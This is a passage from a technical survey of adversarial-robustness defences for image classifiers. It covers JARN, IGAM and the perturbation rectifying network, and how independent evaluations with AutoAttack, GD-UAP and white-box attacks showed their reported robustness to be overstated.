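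JARN's accuracy also falls by nearly half each time the number of attack steps doubles, and it shows no sign of levelling off at 20. Seven-step adversarial training loses only 1.4 points between 10 and 20 attack steps.

### JARN under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein retrained JARN on CIFAR-10 using its developers' code, then attacked it using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network is a useful comparison.

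| Attack | JARN | Madry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 87.14% |
| APGD-CE | 2.06% | 44.75% |
| APGD-DLR, nine target classes | 0.53% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 58.13% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 71.43% | 53.10% |
| All four | 0.26% | 44.04% |
| Originally reported | 15.5% | 47.04% |

JARN classified only 26 of the 10,000 test images correctly under all four attacks. The two versions of PGD caused almost all of the drop in accuracy, while FAB and Square Attack contributed little. Among the 25 deterministic CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at this budget, JARN ranked second to last under the four attacks combined. It would have ranked first under Square Attack alone and second under FAB alone.

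Square Attack tries random changes to square patches of the image, and a network trained on noisy images may be fairly robust to such crude changes. FAB treats the decision boundary as locally flat, so it could perform poorly where the boundary is strongly curved. Croce and Hein do not investigate either explanation for JARN.

Chan and colleagues had tested JARN for gradient masking by attacking it with adversarial examples computed on other networks. JARN's accuracy was 17.4% on examples from a second copy of JARN, trained from a different starting point, and 76.7% on examples from an adversarially trained network. The white-box attack was stronger than both, reducing accuracy to 15.5%, so they concluded that JARN did not rely on masking.

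They may well have been right, but the network still wasn't robust. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD with the same cross-entropy loss, using 100 steps and five restarts, and it reduced JARN's accuracy to 1.89%. Most of the reported robustness disappeared when the same kind of attack ran for longer. Step size also mattered, since PGD with steps of 2ε left 9.67% accuracy.

Automatic checks for masking can miss this problem. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes a RobustBench flag that marks an evaluation as possibly flawed when Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. With JARN, the gradient-based attacks find the lower accuracy, so the flag would not be triggered, even for the original 20-step evaluation. A plot of accuracy against the number of steps would have been more revealing.

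The reported MNIST result deserves similar caution. Chan and colleagues measured 98.1% accuracy for JARN under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, while an undefended network scored 0%. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST networks with AutoAttack at the same ε, and the most robust scored 93.96%.

### JARN combined with adversarial training

Combining JARN with one-step adversarial training looked much more promising. One-step training alone gave 94.5% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.01% under PGD-20. Adding JARN raised PGD-20 accuracy to 46.7%, slightly above that of seven-step adversarial training, and an epoch took 294 seconds, compared with 704 for seven-step training. Chan and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images and found it about as smooth as in the seven-step network, which they took as evidence against obfuscated gradients.

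Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, tested this combination along with 16 other defences based on adversarial training. It came last, with 16.55% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 44.45% for standard adversarial training. They built the combination themselves on top of the released JARN code, so some of the 30-point drop from the reported 46.7% may reflect differences in training. Their network's clean accuracy, about 84%, was close to the original's, but even ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts reduced its accuracy to 19.36%.

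Ma and colleagues attribute part of the overestimate to what they call imbalanced gradients. Many attacks maximise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. An attacker can raise it by increasing the wrong logit or decreasing the correct one, but these may require opposite changes to a pixel. Suppose increasing a pixel value would raise the wrong logit at a rate of 0.1 and the correct logit at a rate of 1. The margin loss's gradient is then −0.9, so the attack decreases the pixel value. If the correct logit soon stops falling, the attack gets stuck, even though increasing the pixel value to raise the wrong logit might have succeeded.

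They suspect that JARN encourages this imbalance because image-like gradients keep only the salient part of the picture and shrink the gradients of the other classes. For its first 20 steps, their Margin Decomposition attack targets only one of the margin's two logits, switching to the other on each restart. It then attacks the full margin for the remaining 80 steps. This reduced accuracy from 19.36% under ordinary PGD to 17.32%, so the imbalance explains only about two further points. AutoAttack reduces accuracy slightly more without the decomposition, probably because it targets several wrong classes in turn.

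The choice of attack made a far bigger difference. A 100-step attack on the plain margin loss left the JARN combination with 50.15% accuracy and standard adversarial training with 51.49%. The two look about equally robust under that attack alone, but their accuracies under AutoAttack differ by 28 percentage points.

The combination's 16.55% is also well below the results of other fixes for one-step training. GradAlign, which penalises changes in the gradient's direction, reached about 44% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

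### IGAM: copying a robust network's gradients

The same group soon tried a more specific target, the input gradients of a teacher network that had already undergone adversarial training. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) trained a student network to imitate these gradients, a method they called input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). If the teacher learned a different task, such as recognising handwritten digits, IGAM replaces its last layer, trains the new layer briefly on the student's task, and then freezes the whole teacher.

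The student then minimises three terms:

J(θ, x, y) + λ₁ · L_adv + λ₂ · ‖J_s − J_t‖₂²

J_s and J_t are the student's and teacher's input gradients for the same image. L_adv comes from a discriminator trained to identify which network produced a gradient. The last term fills two gaps in JARN by comparing gradients image by image and constraining their size as well as their appearance.

Both terms contributed to robustness. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy under PGD-20 was 21.7% with both, 16.0% without the squared difference and 3.9% without the discriminator. The discriminator also reduced clean accuracy the most, from 78.4% without it to 62.4% at full strength.

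A teacher and student often take images of different sizes, so the program resizes, crops or pads the student's images before passing them to the teacher. These operations are differentiable, so the teacher's gradient can flow back to the original pixels. The teacher's gradient is zero wherever the image was cut away, and a discriminator could identify the teacher from that border of zeros alone. Chan and colleagues therefore crop both gradients before comparing them.

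Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 include teachers trained on MNIST and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST teacher, new last layer | 33.4% | 0.15% | 0.12% | not reported |
| Its student | 93.6% | 56.9% | 43.5% | not reported |
| Tiny-ImageNet teacher, new last layer | 77.2% | 28.0% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
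| Its student, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Its student, images enlarged by interpolation | 88.7% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 87.3% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The student trained with interpolated images gives the most convincing result. Its accuracy levels off as the attack gets longer, much like that of the adversarially trained network, and ends only 2.3 points lower. It is also more accurate than its teacher on both clean and attacked images, which Chan and colleagues attribute to all of the student's weights being adjustable.

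The MNIST student's 43.5% is much less reliable. Its accuracy dropped by 13 points between 10 and 20 attack steps, slightly more than that of the learned-filter student, which then lost another 14 points by 100 steps. So much robustness also seems odd in a student whose teacher had almost none on CIFAR-10. JARN and these two students all classified about 93% or more of clean images correctly, and all three lost accuracy rapidly as attacks lengthened. The students whose accuracy held steady under longer attacks had lost several points of clean accuracy, as adversarially trained networks do.

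IGAM took 347 seconds per epoch, including a share of the time spent adapting the teacher, compared with 815 seconds for seven-step adversarial training. The IGAM figure excludes the teacher's adversarial training, so IGAM saves time only if a suitable teacher already exists or is used to train several students.

Chan and colleagues used FGSM and PGD but no gradient-free attack, and their work predates AutoAttack. No independent test of IGAM appears to have been published. The levelling-off at 43% is good evidence that IGAM does not share JARN's simple failure, but an attack with a different loss could still expose a weakness.

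### Whether image-like gradients cause robustness

Robust training seems to produce image-like gradients, whatever the method. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing (voting over noisy copies of an image) instead of adversarial training.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which differ in how they affect accuracy and how closely gradients match human perception, so more robustness does not simply mean better-looking gradients. The paper explains this match by off-manifold robustness, meaning resistance to changes that lead away from realistic images.

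There is also evidence for the reverse, that image-like gradients lead to robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly for gradients that match human perception and report significant robustness on several datasets and architectures. Adding their objective to adversarial training improved robustness further. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues aligned a transformer's gradients with image edges, and it kept 35% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet.

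JARN's 0.26% doesn't contradict these results, because JARN put a weaker constraint on the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared each gradient with the edges of the image it came from, while JARN's discriminator only checked whether the gradient could pass for a photograph. They also aligned the gradient of a class's logit, while JARN uses the gradient of the loss, which had not worked for them. No controlled experiment has shown which of these differences matters, but a gradient that merely looks like a picture is clearly not enough for robustness.

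Some later work matches gradients directly, without a second network. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) reports that the input gradient grows almost in proportion to the size of an attack. Its method therefore penalises the L2 norm of the difference between the gradient at an adversarial example and the gradient at a version of the same image refined to be harmless. Both gradients come from a single network trained from scratch, so the method needs no robust teacher. However, it does need adversarial examples, which GREAT and JARN were designed to avoid.

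## How a perturbation rectifying network is built and trained

A perturbation rectifying network (PRN) repairs an image before it is classified. It leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, whereas gradient penalties and gradient-adversarial training alter them. Akhtar, Liu and Mian designed the PRN to counter universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that fool a classifier when added to most images. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), they describe it as the first defence dedicated to that threat.

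Retraining the classifier had brought only a modest improvement. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F, an ImageNet network, for five more epochs with one of ten universal patterns added to about half the images. A new pattern computed for the retrained network changed 76.2% of predictions, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the figure was 80.0%. A rectifier also suits a network already in use, because its owner doesn't have to modify it.

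The defence has two trained parts: a rectifier that removes patterns from images, and a detector that determines whether the classifier should receive the rectified image or the original.

### The rectifier

The rectifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns one of the same size. Its layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces one feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position.

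| Stage | Feature maps produced |
|---|---|
| Convolution, 3×3 filters | 64 |
| Five residual blocks, each with two convolutions and ReLU | 64 |
| Convolution, 3×3 filters | 16 |
| Convolution, 3×3 filters | 3, the colour values of the rectified image |

A residual block adds its input to its output, so it only has to learn a correction. But the rectifier as a whole does not add the original image to its final output, so it has to rebuild the entire image even when the image is clean. This may be why rectifying clean images sometimes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1 to 2%.

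If the residual blocks also use 3×3 filters, the usual choice, the rectifier has about 380,000 weights, and each output pixel depends on a 27 by 27 patch of input pixels. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so the rectifier has to recognise the pattern's local texture and can't just memorise a 224 by 224 pattern and subtract it. It also works at full resolution throughout, which takes about 19 billion multiplications per image. That is far more than the limit of about 1.5 billion that GoogLeNet, one of the classifiers it protects, was designed to stay within.

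### Training in front of a frozen classifier

Akhtar and colleagues attach the rectifier to the classifier's first layer and minimise

J(θ_p, b_p) = (1/N) · Σᵢ L(ℓᵢ*, ℓᵢ)

Here θ_p and b_p are the rectifier's weights and biases, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The target ℓᵢ is the label that the classifier alone assigns to the clean version of image i. The rectifier and classifier together produce the prediction ℓᵢ* from an image that may be clean or perturbed.

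Suppose the classifier labels a clean photograph "tabby". With a universal pattern added, the combined network gives "tabby" a probability of 0.02, so the loss is 3.9. If training raises that probability to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.51. The target is always the classifier's own label for the clean photograph, even if it mistakes the tabby for a lynx, so training needs no human labels.

The rectifier is trained by backpropagating the loss through the frozen classifier to its input pixels, and then through the rectifier. The first step gives an input gradient, the same kind of gradient that FGSM uses to move an image away from its correct label. The rectifier learns from it to move the image back towards that label.

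Akhtar and colleagues deliberately allow the rectified image to differ from the clean one, as long as the classifier gives them the same label, so the loss does not compare the two pixel by pixel. The rectifier may therefore succeed partly by adding details that favour the right label, as well as by removing the attacker's pattern.

About half the training images are clean, so that the rectifier doesn't learn a transformation that suits only perturbed images. Akhtar and colleagues train with Adam, using decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, in batches of 64 images for at least five epochs. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls by 10% every 1,000 updates. With 200,000 training images, five epochs take 15,625 updates, and the learning rate ends at about 0.002.

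Borkar (2020), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, later moved the repair inside the classifier by correcting features in at most six layers.

### Why real patterns are slow to compute

A rectifier that trains on only a few patterns may learn to remove only those few. Producing many is hard with the standard algorithm because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every sample image whose predicted label the current pattern does not yet change. With 10,000 images, it can have to solve 10,000 problems per pass, and it usually needs several passes. Akhtar and colleagues needed several hours per pattern for GoogLeNet, and considered generating more than about 100 patterns infeasible.

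Faster methods existed, but they produced weaker patterns. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) describes one that took about a minute and reached a fooling ratio of roughly 60%, below the 80% minimum that Akhtar and colleagues required.

Their solution was to mix a few real patterns into many synthetic ones. This assumes that effective patterns share a small set of directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had tested this assumption on CaffeNet, another ImageNet network. They collected the directions that lead from many images to their nearest decision boundaries, and found the 100-dimensional subspace that best captured them. A random vector from that subspace fooled the network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same length.

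In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, the same group (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) then found a better subspace by looking for directions in which the decision boundary bends towards many images at once. The curvature here is that of the boundary, not the loss. A step in such a direction reaches the boundary sooner than it would if the boundary were flat.

Their theorem measures lengths in multiples of the distance from an image to its nearest boundary. Suppose that, in most directions of an m-dimensional subspace, the boundary bends at least as tightly as a circle of radius 1/κ. A random vector from the subspace then fools the classifier on at least a share 1 − δ of images on average, less a correction for directions that don't bend this way, if its length is

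√(2 · ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

With m = 100, κ = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, this is about 3. Random noise on a CIFAR-10 image would need a length of around √3,072, or 55.

On a small CIFAR-10 network, random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. The standard algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 images, while finding the subspace took 100.

### Turning 20 patterns into 250

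Akhtar and colleagues do not compute any curvature. They assume that real patterns already point in the vulnerable directions, and take a random walk along them. For patterns with an L∞ limit of ξ = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty collection. Calculate the average L2 length of the 20 real patterns, then scale a copy of each pattern to length 1.
2. Repeat the remaining steps until the collection holds the required number of synthetic patterns, which is 230.
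3. Start a new pattern ρ at zero.
4. While the largest entry of ρ is below ξ in absolute value, draw a random number z between 0 and ξ, pick one of the scaled patterns at random, and add z times that pattern to ρ.
5. When the walk stops, keep ρ if its L2 length is at least the average from step 1. Otherwise discard it and start again.

Step 5 is needed because a mixture can reach the limit at one pixel while remaining weak everywhere else. All the steps are positive, so the walk never subtracts a pattern. The negative of a universal pattern need not fool the same images. For a two-class linear classifier, for instance, a pattern that pushes one class over the boundary pushes the other further from it.

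Any reimplementation needs care with the printed step size, because Akhtar and colleagues' program probably took larger steps or scaled the patterns differently. Each printed step has an L2 length of at most 10, but an accepted pattern for GoogLeNet needs a length of about 2,400. Because the real patterns are nearly perpendicular to one another, a walk would take roughly a thousand steps or more to reach that length. By then, all 20 patterns would have contributed similar amounts, and every synthetic pattern would be close to the same average. But the example that Akhtar and colleagues show has a dot product of 0.83 with its closest real pattern, so a single pattern dominates it.

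A second version handles patterns with an L2 limit of 2,000. It draws the length of each step between zero and the length still missing, so the early steps tend to be the largest. If the first step adds 1,200 of pattern A, 800 is missing, and the next step might add 400 of pattern B. If A and B are perpendicular, the total length is √(1,200² + 400²), or about 1,265. Because each step is shorter than the missing length, the total can approach 2,000 but never reach it, except through rounding. The code therefore needs to stop within a small tolerance of 2,000.

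Generating 230 synthetic patterns took about one minute for the L2 type and nearly ten minutes for the L∞ type. Generating 230 real patterns, at three hours each, would take about four weeks. The synthetic patterns generally fooled the networks less often than the real ones, but Akhtar and colleagues report that adding them consistently made training converge sooner and improved the rectifier.

### The detector

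Rectification slightly harms clean images, so a detector uses the difference between each image and its rectified version, I − R(I), to determine whether rectification is necessary.

The pattern is easier to find in the difference between the input image and the rectified image. ImageNet images have an average L2 norm of about 50,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a pattern with a norm of 2,000 is only 4% as large. Subtracting the rectified image removes most of the picture and leaves what the rectifier took out.

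The detector then processes this difference in three steps:

1. It converts the difference to greyscale and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. JPEG compression uses the same transform.
2. It takes the logarithm of each wave's absolute strength. Strengths of 10 and 1,000 become 2.3 and 6.9, so a few strong waves don't swamp the rest.
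3. It passes these numbers to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin. The machine has learned from clean and perturbed training images to answer "clean" or "perturbed".

Akhtar and colleagues also tried removing patterns directly with the cosine transform, by deleting all waves below a chosen strength. GoogLeNet's accuracy on their 10,000 clean test images was 69.30%. When they added L2 test patterns to every image, accuracy was 47.91% with the best deletion threshold and 65.97% with the rectifier. Deleting waves also blurs the image, and a defender would have to choose the threshold without knowing whether the image contains a pattern.

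### Two images through the system

When the input is a clean photograph of a tabby, the rectifier changes little of importance, so the difference between the original and the rectified version contains no pattern that the detector recognises. The detector classifies the photograph as clean, and the system discards the rectified version and passes the original to the classifier, which gives the same label it would have given without the defence.

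Suppose an attacker adds a universal pattern to the same photograph. The classifier alone would probably mislabel it. The rectifier removes much of the pattern, so the pattern appears in the difference and the detector labels the image "perturbed". The system sends the rectified image to the classifier only after this detection, and the classifier should again label it "tabby".

If the detector raises a false alarm, the classifier receives a rectified version of a clean image, which usually does little harm. But a perturbation that the detector misses reaches the classifier intact, however good the rectifier is. The rectifier has to run on every image because the detector needs its output.

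### How Akhtar and colleagues tested it

They protected three ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-F, chosen because it was feasible to compute patterns for them. All the images came from ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set. For each classifier, they used 10,000 images to compute 25 patterns with an L∞ size of 10 and 25 with an L2 size of 2,000. They limited the dot product between any two patterns of the same type to 0.15, so that the test patterns would not be near copies of the training ones.

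Training used 20 patterns of each type, and testing used another 5. The training set contained 200,000 crops, five from each of 40,000 images. About half of the crops had a pattern added, chosen at random from the extended set of 250. The other 10,000 images formed the test set, so none of the test images or test patterns had been used in training.

The tests follow two protocols. Protocol A uses all 10,000 test images, and Protocol B uses only those the classifier labels correctly when clean. In both, each image has a 50% chance of receiving one of the five test patterns.

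Four metrics summarise the results, where "accuracy" is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly:

- **PRN-gain** is the accuracy on rectified perturbed images minus the accuracy on the same images without rectification, divided by the former.
- **PRN-restoration** is the accuracy when the rectifier processes every image in the half-clean test set, divided by the accuracy on clean images.
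- **Detection rate** is the share of images that the detector correctly identifies as clean or perturbed.
- **Defence rate** is the accuracy of the whole system on the half-clean test set, divided by the accuracy on clean images.

For example, GoogLeNet's PRN-gain for L2 patterns under Protocol A was 77.0%. Its accuracy after rectification was 65.97%, so the gain implies an accuracy of about 15% without rectification and an actual improvement of about 51 percentage points. The defence rate was 97.4%, which means the system classified about 67.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 69.3% when all of them were clean.

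The clean half inflates the defence rate. With no defence, GoogLeNet would classify about 69% of the clean half and 15% of the perturbed half correctly, which gives a defence rate of about 61%. The useful range is therefore about 61% to 100%.

### Detection and defence rates

Akhtar and colleagues trained the defence separately on L2 and L∞ patterns, then tested each version on both types. The detection rates below are for Protocol A, and the defence rates are for Protocols A and B.

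| Classifier | Test patterns | Detection, trained on same norm | Defence (A / B) | Detection, trained on other norm | Defence (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | L2 | 94.6% | 97.4% / 94.8% | 92.4% | 97.5% / 94.9% |
| GoogLeNet | L∞ | 98.5% | 96.4% / 93.7% | 81.3% | 94.3% / 91.6% |
| CaffeNet | L2 | 98.1% | 96.4% / 93.6% | 84.2% | 93.6% / 90.1% |
| CaffeNet | L∞ | 97.8% | 95.2% / 92.5% | 97.9% | 93.2% / 90.0% |
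| VGG-F | L2 | 92.5% | 95.5% / 91.4% | 92.5% | 90.0% / 85.9% |
| VGG-F | L∞ | 98.6% | 92.2% / 87.9% | 98.1% | 93.7% / 89.1% |

The preprint's abstract gives a success rate of up to 97.5%, which is the best defence rate in the table. The abstract of Akhtar and colleagues' 2018 conference version gives 96.4%. Both figures are relative to the classifier's accuracy on clean images, and neither is a robust accuracy.

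Protocol B gives lower figures than Protocol A because it does not count cases where the defence happens to correct a mistake the classifier would have made on the clean image. For GoogLeNet and L2 patterns, such corrections account for about 1.8 of the 67.5 percentage points under Protocol A. Protocol B is therefore the better measure of how often the defence preserves a correct label.

Even Protocol B averages over clean and perturbed images. If every remaining error fell on the perturbed half, GoogLeNet's 94.8% would mean that about 10% of perturbed images still fooled it, and the share for VGG-F with L∞ patterns would be 24%. The true shares are probably a little lower, because some errors come from false alarms.

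The detector contributes less than the rectifier. Rectifying every image gave GoogLeNet a PRN-restoration of 97.0% under Protocol A and 92.4% under Protocol B, and using the detector raised these figures by 0.4 and 2.4 points. The detector's largest contribution under Protocol B with matching norms was 5.2 points, for VGG-F with L2 patterns.

### Patterns with a different norm

Training the rectifier on patterns limited in a different norm from the test patterns lowered its defence rate by at most 5.5 points. For VGG-F, training on L2 patterns worked slightly better against L∞ patterns than training on L∞ patterns did. This is evidence that the rectifier learns something that applies to more than one norm. However, the same algorithm produced both types of pattern, and *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that the rectifier did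 very poorly against patterns made by a different method.

The lowest detection rate, 81.3%, came from testing an L2-trained detector on GoogLeNet's L∞ patterns. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to the patterns' smaller size, an average L2 length of about 2,400 compared with about 2,850 for the other two networks. But a mismatch between the training and test patterns seems a better explanation than size alone, because GoogLeNet's detectors were at least 92.4% accurate on the L2 patterns, which are even smaller, at 2,000.

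The same detector was 94.6% accurate in the L2 test, so it raised false alarms on at most about 11% of clean images. With so few false alarms, its 81.3% accuracy in the L∞ test means it missed at least a quarter of the L∞ patterns. The defence rate was still 94.3%. If the figures are right, most of the missed patterns did no damage, either because the classifier still labelled the image correctly or because it would have been wrong anyway.

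### Patterns from a different network

Universal patterns made for one network often fool others, and Akhtar and colleagues expected the defence to transfer too. They trained it on patterns for one network and tested it on patterns for another. The defence rates below are for L∞ patterns under Protocol A.

| Training patterns computed for | Tested on GoogLeNet patterns | Tested on CaffeNet patterns | Tested on VGG-F patterns |
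|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 96.4% | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 95.2% | 88.9% |
| VGG-F | 88.4% | 93.5% | 92.2% |

The defence carries over well between VGG-F and CaffeNet, which have similar architectures. Attacks also carry over well between these two networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that L∞ patterns made for either network fooled the other on 72% to 74% of images, but patterns transferred to or from GoogLeNet worked on only 44% to 48%.

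Training on GoogLeNet's patterns gave by far the worst results on the other networks. An unprotected CaffeNet would have a defence rate of about 60% against its own patterns, so 73.8% is a limited improvement. Under Protocol B, the lowest figure was 68.2%, for VGG-F's patterns. The abstract calls the protection of a second network "comparable", which fits VGG-F and CaffeNet but not these results.

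GoogLeNet is a poor source of training patterns but a reasonable target. The attacks' transfer rates do not explain this, since they are similar in both directions. Pattern size doesn't explain it either. With L2 patterns, which all have the same length, a defence trained on GoogLeNet's patterns still scored only 77.3% on CaffeNet's, compared with 87.3% for a defence trained on CaffeNet's patterns and tested on GoogLeNet's.

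### The case for keeping the rectifier secret

Akhtar and colleagues computed every test pattern for the classifier alone, so their results apply to an attacker who ignores the rectifier. They acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker who knows about the rectifier could do better. The rectifier and classifier are differentiable end to end, so anyone who has both can compute patterns for them as a single network.

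The defence is a wrapper around the classifier, so its owner can keep the rectifier and detector secret even if the classifier is public. They consider this highly desirable in practice. They also expect the detector to catch stronger perturbations more easily, which would limit what an attacker could gain from a leaked rectifier.

A defender can keep the trained weights secret, but the architecture and training procedure are published. Under the threat model that Athalye and colleagues recommend, an attacker knows the architecture and procedure and could use them to train a substitute rectifier.

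The argument about detection depends on whether "stronger" means larger or more effective. A larger pattern gives the rectifier more to remove and should leave a clearer trace in the difference. But a pattern computed for the rectifier and classifier together could be more effective within the same limit of 10, by pointing in a direction that the rectifier has not learned to remove.

A network with a differentiable front end can still be hard to attack using gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, trained such a front end before a frozen classifier and found the combination unusually resistant to gradient attacks, including two from AutoAttack. Only an attack on the combined network can show how much protection a rectifier still gives once it is no longer secret.

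## Rectifying networks against unseen and adaptive attacks

Akhtar and colleagues tested PRN under favourable conditions. The same algorithm produced the training and test patterns, the same size limits applied to both, and the attacker did not account for the rectifier. Two other groups later changed these conditions one at a time, and each change removed much of the protection.

### Patterns from another algorithm

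The standard algorithm for universal perturbations pushes sample images over decision boundaries. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu describe GD-UAP, which takes no account of the classifier's decisions. It searches for the pattern v that produces the strongest responses in the network's convolutional layers:

maximise over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ: Σᵢ ln ‖lᵢ(v)‖₂

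Here lᵢ(v) is the output of layer i when the network receives the pattern. Strong false responses in early layers disturb the features that later layers compute, which often changes the prediction. The basic version needs no images. A second version adds the pattern to random noise with the same average and range as photographs, and a third adds it to real training images.

In 2018 Mopuri and colleagues put PRN in front of GoogLeNet, using the PRN developers' code, and compared it with simple filters. The table gives fooling ratios for patterns with ξ = 10, along with accuracy on clean images.

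| Defence | Clean accuracy | Standard algorithm | GD-UAP, no images | GD-UAP, noise | GD-UAP, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74% | 78.5% | 58.62% | 71.44% | 83.54% |
| PRN | 68.90% | 21.35% | 31.34% | 46.60% | 52.50% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.16% | 31.40% | 29.34% | 41.84% | 44.62% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.12% | 32.78% | 25.80% | 35.62% | 32.66% |
| Bilateral filtering | 60.28% | 22.74% | 17.06% | 21.50% | 22.34% |

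PRN prevented almost three quarters of the prediction changes caused by patterns from the algorithm used to train it, but only about a third of those caused by the strongest GD-UAP pattern. Bilateral filtering averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which removes fine texture but keeps edges. It needs no training and worked about equally well on all the patterns, but it lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 0.8 for PRN.

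A rough estimate, assuming correct and incorrect predictions change equally often, puts accuracy under the strongest GD-UAP pattern at about 33% with PRN and 47% with bilateral filtering. Under the standard algorithm's pattern, accuracy is about 54% with PRN and 47% with the filter. PRN is therefore the better choice only if the defender has correctly guessed which algorithm the attacker uses. The test doesn't show that bilateral filtering is secure, because the attacker ignored the filters too.

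Borkar, Heide and Karam found the same weakness in 2020 with other attack algorithms. They used Akhtar and colleagues' restoration measure, which is accuracy on a half-clean, half-perturbed test set as a fraction of clean accuracy. On CaffeNet, adding PRN lowered restoration from 0.670 to 0.660 against patterns from a generator network called NAG, and from 0.815 to 0.732 against patterns built from singular vectors. PRN helped only against patterns from an earlier version of GD-UAP, raising restoration from 0.645 to 0.729.

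PRN also made almost no difference on VGG-16, even against patterns from the standard algorithm. Restoration was 0.690 with PRN and 0.681 without it. Akhtar and colleagues had not trained a rectifier for VGG-16, so this one was probably trained on another network's patterns.

### Larger patterns

The clean half of the test set inflates restoration, just as it inflates the defence rate. If the defence leaves accuracy on clean images unchanged, the clean half contributes exactly 0.5 to the restoration, and

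accuracy on perturbed images ÷ accuracy on clean images = 2 × restoration − 1

The conversion turns a restoration of 0.936 into 0.87 and one of 0.603 into 0.21. A restoration of 0.5 means that the classifier gets every perturbed image wrong. Undefended CaffeNet has a restoration of 0.596 and a clean accuracy of 56.4%, which implies 10.8% accuracy on perturbed images, close to the 10.9% that Borkar and colleagues measured.

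They trained several defences for CaffeNet on patterns with ξ = 10, then tested them on larger ones. The table shows the results converted to a share of clean accuracy, with their own defence in the last column.

| Size of test pattern, ξ | No defence | PRN | PRN with detector | Selective feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
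| 20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

Increasing the pattern's size by half reduces PRN's accuracy on perturbed images from about 49% to 12%. The true figures are slightly higher, because rectification lowers accuracy a little on clean images. If it lowers accuracy by 2%, the 0.21 becomes 0.23.

PRN was designed for patterns of up to ξ = 10, but nothing stops an attacker from using larger ones, such as ξ = 15. Borkar and colleagues note that the patterns are no longer imperceptible at ξ = 25, but the rectifier fails well before that. A defender could train on larger patterns.

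Akhtar and colleagues had expected their detector to catch stronger patterns more easily. It may do so, but at ξ = 15 adding the detector raised restoration only from 0.603 to 0.604. Even if the detector flags every perturbed image, the classifier still receives the rectified versions and misclassifies most of them. Detection would be more useful if the system refused to classify flagged images, although an attacker could then shut it down by adding a pattern to every image.

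### Attacking through the rectifier

Borkar and colleagues also treated the rectifier and CaffeNet as a single network and ran the standard algorithm on the combination, with ξ back at 10. The resulting pattern had a fooling ratio of 0.87, compared with 0.9 for CaffeNet alone, so the rectifier provides almost no protection once the attacker has access to it. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) had already objected in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that PRN assumes the attacker is unaware of it.

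The tests with larger patterns include results with the detector, but the descriptions of the GD-UAP comparison and the white-box attack do not mention it. The detector probably would not have helped much against the white-box attack, because when it flags the pattern, the classifier receives the rectified image, which fools it 87% of the time. The detector could help only by missing a pattern that does not fool the classifier without rectification.

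An attacker could remove even that chance by looking for a pattern that succeeds in both cases:

k(x + v) ≠ k(x) and k(R(x + v)) ≠ k(x)

Here k is the classifier's predicted label and R is the rectifier. If both conditions hold, the detector's decision makes no difference, so the attacker doesn't need to fool it. The attacker could search for such a pattern by computing both losses for each sample image and raising the smaller one. Meeting two conditions with one pattern is harder than meeting one, so the fooling ratio might be lower than 0.87.

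If the system rejects flagged images, the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. All the detector's steps have usable derivatives almost everywhere, so the attacker could add the detector's score to the loss, as Tramèr and colleagues did with other detectors.

### Repairing features inside the classifier

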